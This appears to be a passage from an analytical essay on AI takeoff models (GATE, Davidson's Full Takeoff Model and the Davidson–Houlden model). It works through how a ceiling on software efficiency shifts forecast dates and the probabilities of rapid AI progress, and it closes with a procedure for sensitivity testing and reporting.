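The delay in years that a budget in OOMs implies depends on how fast physical compute grows. The next table combines GATE's slowdown rule with steady growth in the physical compute used for training. Underlying software growth is 0.3 OOMs a year (a continuous rate of 0.7). The table uses two growth rates for physical compute. The faster is fourfold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The slower is 1.6-fold a year, or 0.2 OOMs, roughly what hardware and spending contribute in Davidson's calculation without AI automation.

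Years until software and physical compute together supply the required gain:

| Ceiling | 8.3 OOMs, compute grows 4-fold a year | 8.3 OOMs, 1.6-fold | 3.3 OOMs, 4-fold | 3.3 OOMs, 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 10^8 | 9.7 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| 10^4 | 10.2 | 24.6 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 33.0 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

Switching from GATE's highest ceiling to its lowest delays meeting the default requirement by less than two years if hardware grows quickly, but by 13 years if it grows slowly. For the lower requirement, the delay is about four months with fast hardware growth and two and a half years with slow growth.

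The small differences in the fast-growth column depend on physical compute growing fourfold every year, which is hardest to believe where the ceiling is lowest. Under a ceiling of 50, that growth would have to continue for more than 11 years, multiplying compute by about seven million. If chip supply couldn't keep up, the delay would be closer to the one in the slow-growth column.

Much of the delay also comes from the slowdown rule rather than the height of the ceiling. With fast hardware growth and no ceiling, software has gained only 2.8 OOMs when AI meets the default requirement. A hard stop at 10^4 would therefore cause no delay, while GATE's rule with the same ceiling adds a year. With slow hardware growth, a hard stop at 10^4 gives 21.5 years and GATE's rule gives 24.6.

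A full GATE run could show a larger or smaller effect, because its planner decides how much to spend on chips. A lower ceiling makes chips more necessary but each chip less productive, so the planner might buy more or fewer. Users can check this in GATE's online sandbox by changing only S_max. It is also worth comparing the output forecasts as well as the dates, since the ceiling limits how many AI workers the chips can run.

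### The sensitivity analysis from 2023

Davidson tested the Full Takeoff Model in two ways. First, he moved each parameter from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he ranks the seven that matter most for the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them:

1. The training requirement
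2. The gap in effective compute between the 20% and 100% levels
3. How much faster research goes when research effort doubles
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold research back
7. How far longer computation can replace training

The software ceiling is not on the list, and the summary doesn't show how many years the forecast shifts when the ceiling changes. Either the ceiling mattered less than the seven items listed or Davidson didn't vary it.

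His second test was a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each with randomly chosen inputs. Half of the draws for each parameter fell between its conservative value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and its aggressive value. He also correlated some inputs, so that a high training requirement, for example, tended to come with a large gap between the 20% and 100% levels. None of the three correlations he calls most important involves the software ceiling.

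Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) explains how the ceiling enters the equations, which the summary does not. As in the later Forethought model, r falls steadily to zero at the limit for both hardware and software.

The *Takeoff speeds report* says that hardware limits at or above 10^25 FLOP per dollar don't significantly affect the results. It also says that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for $1 an hour and performed about 10^14 FLOP a second, which is 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. So a hardware limit more than 7 orders of magnitude above the A100's FLOP per dollar made little difference.

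This doesn't show that a software limit 7 OOMs away would have as little effect. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has brought about five doublings of hardware efficiency but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Hardware returns can therefore fall a long way and stay above 1, while software returns fall below 1 after a fifth of the distance to the limit, or 1.4 OOMs if the limit is 7 OOMs away.

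### How many years a shortfall would cost

Davidson's other results give a rough idea of the delay a software ceiling could cause in his model. If the ceiling leaves software one OOM less efficient than it would otherwise have been, physical compute has to supply one more OOM, much as it would if the training requirement were ten times higher. His best-guess scenarios show the effect of a higher requirement:

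| Training requirement, 2020 algorithms | Gap between the 20% and 100% levels | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2050 |

The forecast date of full automation moves by about two years per OOM. The Monte Carlo results show a similar rate, with the median date moving from 2043 to 2034 when the median requirement falls from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP. A ceiling that left software two OOMs short would therefore delay full automation by around four years.

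The real delay could be longer. Less efficient software also means fewer AI researchers, which slows hardware and software progress before full automation. In the table, the gap also widens as the requirement rises, so AI starts to speed up research relatively earlier in the harder scenarios, which hides part of the delay.

Whether software falls short depends on how much of its progress comes before the milestone. In the Monte Carlo runs, the median doubling time for software is 2.9 years at ten years before full automation, 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before and 0.2 years at one year before. Interpolating between these figures gives about 1.1 OOMs of software progress in the first eight of the ten years, 0.7 in the ninth and at least 1.5 in the last. The total is approximate because the medians come from different runs. A hard stop 4 OOMs above the level at the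 start of those ten years would hardly limit progress before the milestone, and one at 50 times that level would limit it only in the last two years.

In the same simulations, software improves extremely fast after the milestone. Mainly for this reason, Davidson expects AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. A ceiling that barely changed the date of the milestone could still stop this second stage early.

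### Simulations with nearer and farther limits

Davidson and Houlden ran the Forethought model with the software limit set at 7, 10.5 and 14 years of progress beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. With a more distant limit, progress accelerates for longer and levels off at a higher point.

The next table uses the paper's published rule to calculate the most years of AI progress that occur in any 12-month period when only r and the limit change. The other inputs stay at their medians, so automation initially makes software progress eight times faster. One year of AI progress counts as eight software doublings, as the paper's headline results imply.

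| r at the start | Limit 7 years away | 10.5 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 2.4 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| 3.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |

The ceiling has almost no effect on the forecast in the top row, where r is 0.6, because progress slows so quickly that software covers only a small part of the distance to the ceiling in its fastest year. It determines nearly everything in the bottom row, where r is 3.6. There, software reaches the lowest ceiling in under four months and then stops improving.

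At the median r of 1.2, doubling the distance to the ceiling adds 1.3 years of progress to the fastest year. Software accounted for half of past progress, so if software advances at eight times its old speed and compute doesn't grow, overall progress is four years per year. Results at the median stay fairly close to that rate because r is close to 1.

The ceiling matters more when the initial speed-up is larger, because more software progress fits into the year and software gets closer to its limit. If automation initially makes software progress 32 times faster (the top of Davidson and Houlden's range) and r is 1.2, the fastest year contains 5.0 years of progress with the nearest limit and 7.8 with the farthest.

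The fastest year measures speed, but a forecaster may care more about how capable AI eventually becomes. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. 30 million superhuman AI researchers would then replace 30,000 at the level of top experts. A million-fold gain is 6 OOMs, which even the lowest limit in Davidson and Houlden's range allows. The choice between 6 and 16 OOMs affects what could happen beyond that point and how quickly AI gets there.

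### The ceiling and the published probabilities

Davidson and Houlden's Monte Carlo analysis varies four inputs. The initial speed-up, r and the penalty for working in parallel have log-uniform distributions, meaning that equal ratios are equally likely. The distance to the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 16 years of progress. The results are:

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
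|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past, and might be more than ten times as fast. The threefold speed requires a large enough initial boost and a high enough r that progress doesn't slow down too soon. The tenfold speed also requires a limit more than 10 OOMs away and returns that stay favourable until software is close to that limit. They rule out a thirtyfold speed unless software can improve by about 30 OOMs or AI finds a radically different way to make progress.

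The published inputs are enough to work out how much the 18% depends on the ceiling, without new simulations. In 40% of the draws, the limit is less than 10 years of progress away, so that much progress can't happen at any speed. All of the 18% must come from the other 60% of draws, where the probability is therefore 18/60, or 30%. A forecaster who is sure the limit is below 10 OOMs should replace 18% with zero, and one who accepts the rest of the model but is sure the limit is between 10 and 16 OOMs should use 30%.

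Davidson tried raising the top of the range from 16 to 22 after readers criticized it, which puts 75% of the draws above 10. A higher limit never slows progress in this model, so the probability must be at least 75% of 30%, or about 22%.

The chance of at least three years of progress in one year depends less on the ceiling, because every ceiling in the range allows three years of progress. A lower ceiling still reduces this chance by making r fall faster. GATE's default ceiling, however, would make even three years of progress impossible, because it is only about 1.5 OOMs when converted to the Forethought model's baseline.

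The variant that begins with the AI of 2025 has a more distant limit, but it doesn't isolate the ceiling's effect because it also has a higher median r, starts earlier and phases in the effect of automation over five years. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% in the comparison run to 32%, while the chance of at least three rises only from 56% to 59%. In the main model, moving the limit to the variant's range of 9–19 years would by itself raise the 18% chance of ten years' progress to at least 27%, since 90% of the draws would then be above 10. The farther limit could therefore account for much of the increase.

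### When r and the ceiling move together

Davidson and Houlden assume that software is now about 10 OOMs from its limit when they estimate a median r of 1.2. But their simulations sample r and the limit independently, so r has the same distribution whether the limit is 6 or 16 OOMs away.

By their own reasoning, a nearer limit should come with a lower r. Their estimate before allowing for the limit is 1.7, and they expect software to gain about 3 OOMs before automation. If the limit is m OOMs away, the median r at automation is

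r = 1.7 × (1 − 3/m)

This formula repeats a mismatch in the paper. Davidson and Houlden count the 10 OOMs from today's software, but their estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs starts from the later AI that automates research. If m is the distance from that later AI, the distance from today is m + 3, and the formula becomes

r = 1.7 × m/(m + 3)

This gives an r of 1.3 instead of 1.2 when m is 11, the middle of their range. The next table shows the most years of progress in any 12 months when r is independent of the limit and when it follows each formula. Values of r are in brackets.

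| Treatment of r | Limit 7 years away | 10.5 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the limit | 3.6 (1.20) | 4.4 (1.20) | 4.9 (1.20) |
| Linked, distance counted from today | 2.6 (0.97) | 4.5 (1.21) | 6.6 (1.34) |
| Linked, distance counted from automation | 3.6 (1.19) | 5.4 (1.32) | 7.5 (1.40) |

Doubling the distance to the limit adds 1.3 years of progress if r stays fixed and about four years if r changes too. Varying the ceiling while holding r fixed therefore understates the ceiling's effect at the median by a factor of three.

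In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden defend sampling r independently of p, the parameter that sets how quickly progress accelerates or slows down, even though both depend on the same underlying quantities. They argue that the best evidence is about r itself, as the ratio of growth in software to growth in research effort. That argument doesn't justify sampling r independently of the ceiling, because the data measure r in the past, and they had to assume a distance to the limit to estimate r at the time of automation.

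The link would probably change the headline probabilities less than it changes the comparison between ceilings. It moves the median r by about 20% in either direction, while the full range for r extends threefold each way. It would still raise the chance of ten years of progress in one year, because that much progress is possible only in draws with a distant limit, and those draws would get a higher r. For three years of progress, the lower r in some draws would partly offset the higher r in others.

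### A procedure for testing and reporting

One-at-a-time tests like Davidson's are easy to read, but they miss effects that depend on another input. In the calculations above, the ceiling could look irrelevant or decisive depending on the training requirement, the growth of physical compute and r. A modeller can cover these cases in a few steps:

1. **Choose the result to test before running anything.** It should be a number, such as the year when AI can do all tasks or the chance of ten years of progress in one year.
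2. **Do the compute budget by hand.** Take the training requirement in OOMs, then subtract the size of the current largest run, the allowance for longer computation and the ceiling. If chips can easily supply what is left, the height of the ceiling probably matters little for the date, and the next thing to check is the slowdown rule.
3. **Run low, middle and high ceilings with everything else fixed.** Repeat the runs with a hard stop, to separate the height of the ceiling from the shape of the slowdown.
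4. **Repeat them with the linked inputs adjusted.** A higher training requirement should come with a higher ceiling, and a nearer limit with a lower r. Report both sets of results, because the first shows what the ceiling does alone and the second what a change of belief about it implies.
5. **Try the cases where the ceiling should matter most.** For the date, these are a high training requirement and slow growth in chips. For progress after automation, they are a high r and a large initial speed-up.
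6. **Group Monte Carlo results by ceiling.** A modeller who has saved the draws can compare those with low and high ceilings without running new simulations. Davidson threw out draws that implied AI could already automate more of the economy than it did, and a modeller can likewise discard ceilings that software has already passed.
7. **Report the tipping point.** State the ceiling at which the conclusion changes, along with its baseline, the slowdown rule and the values of T and r.

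For the 18% estimate, such a report could read: "Assuming a limit of 6 to 16 OOMs, measured from the first AI that automates AI research, the probability of ten years of AI progress in one year is 18%. The probability is zero if the limit is below 10 OOMs and averages 30% if the limit is between 10 and 16. The median r is 1.2 and does not vary with the limit."
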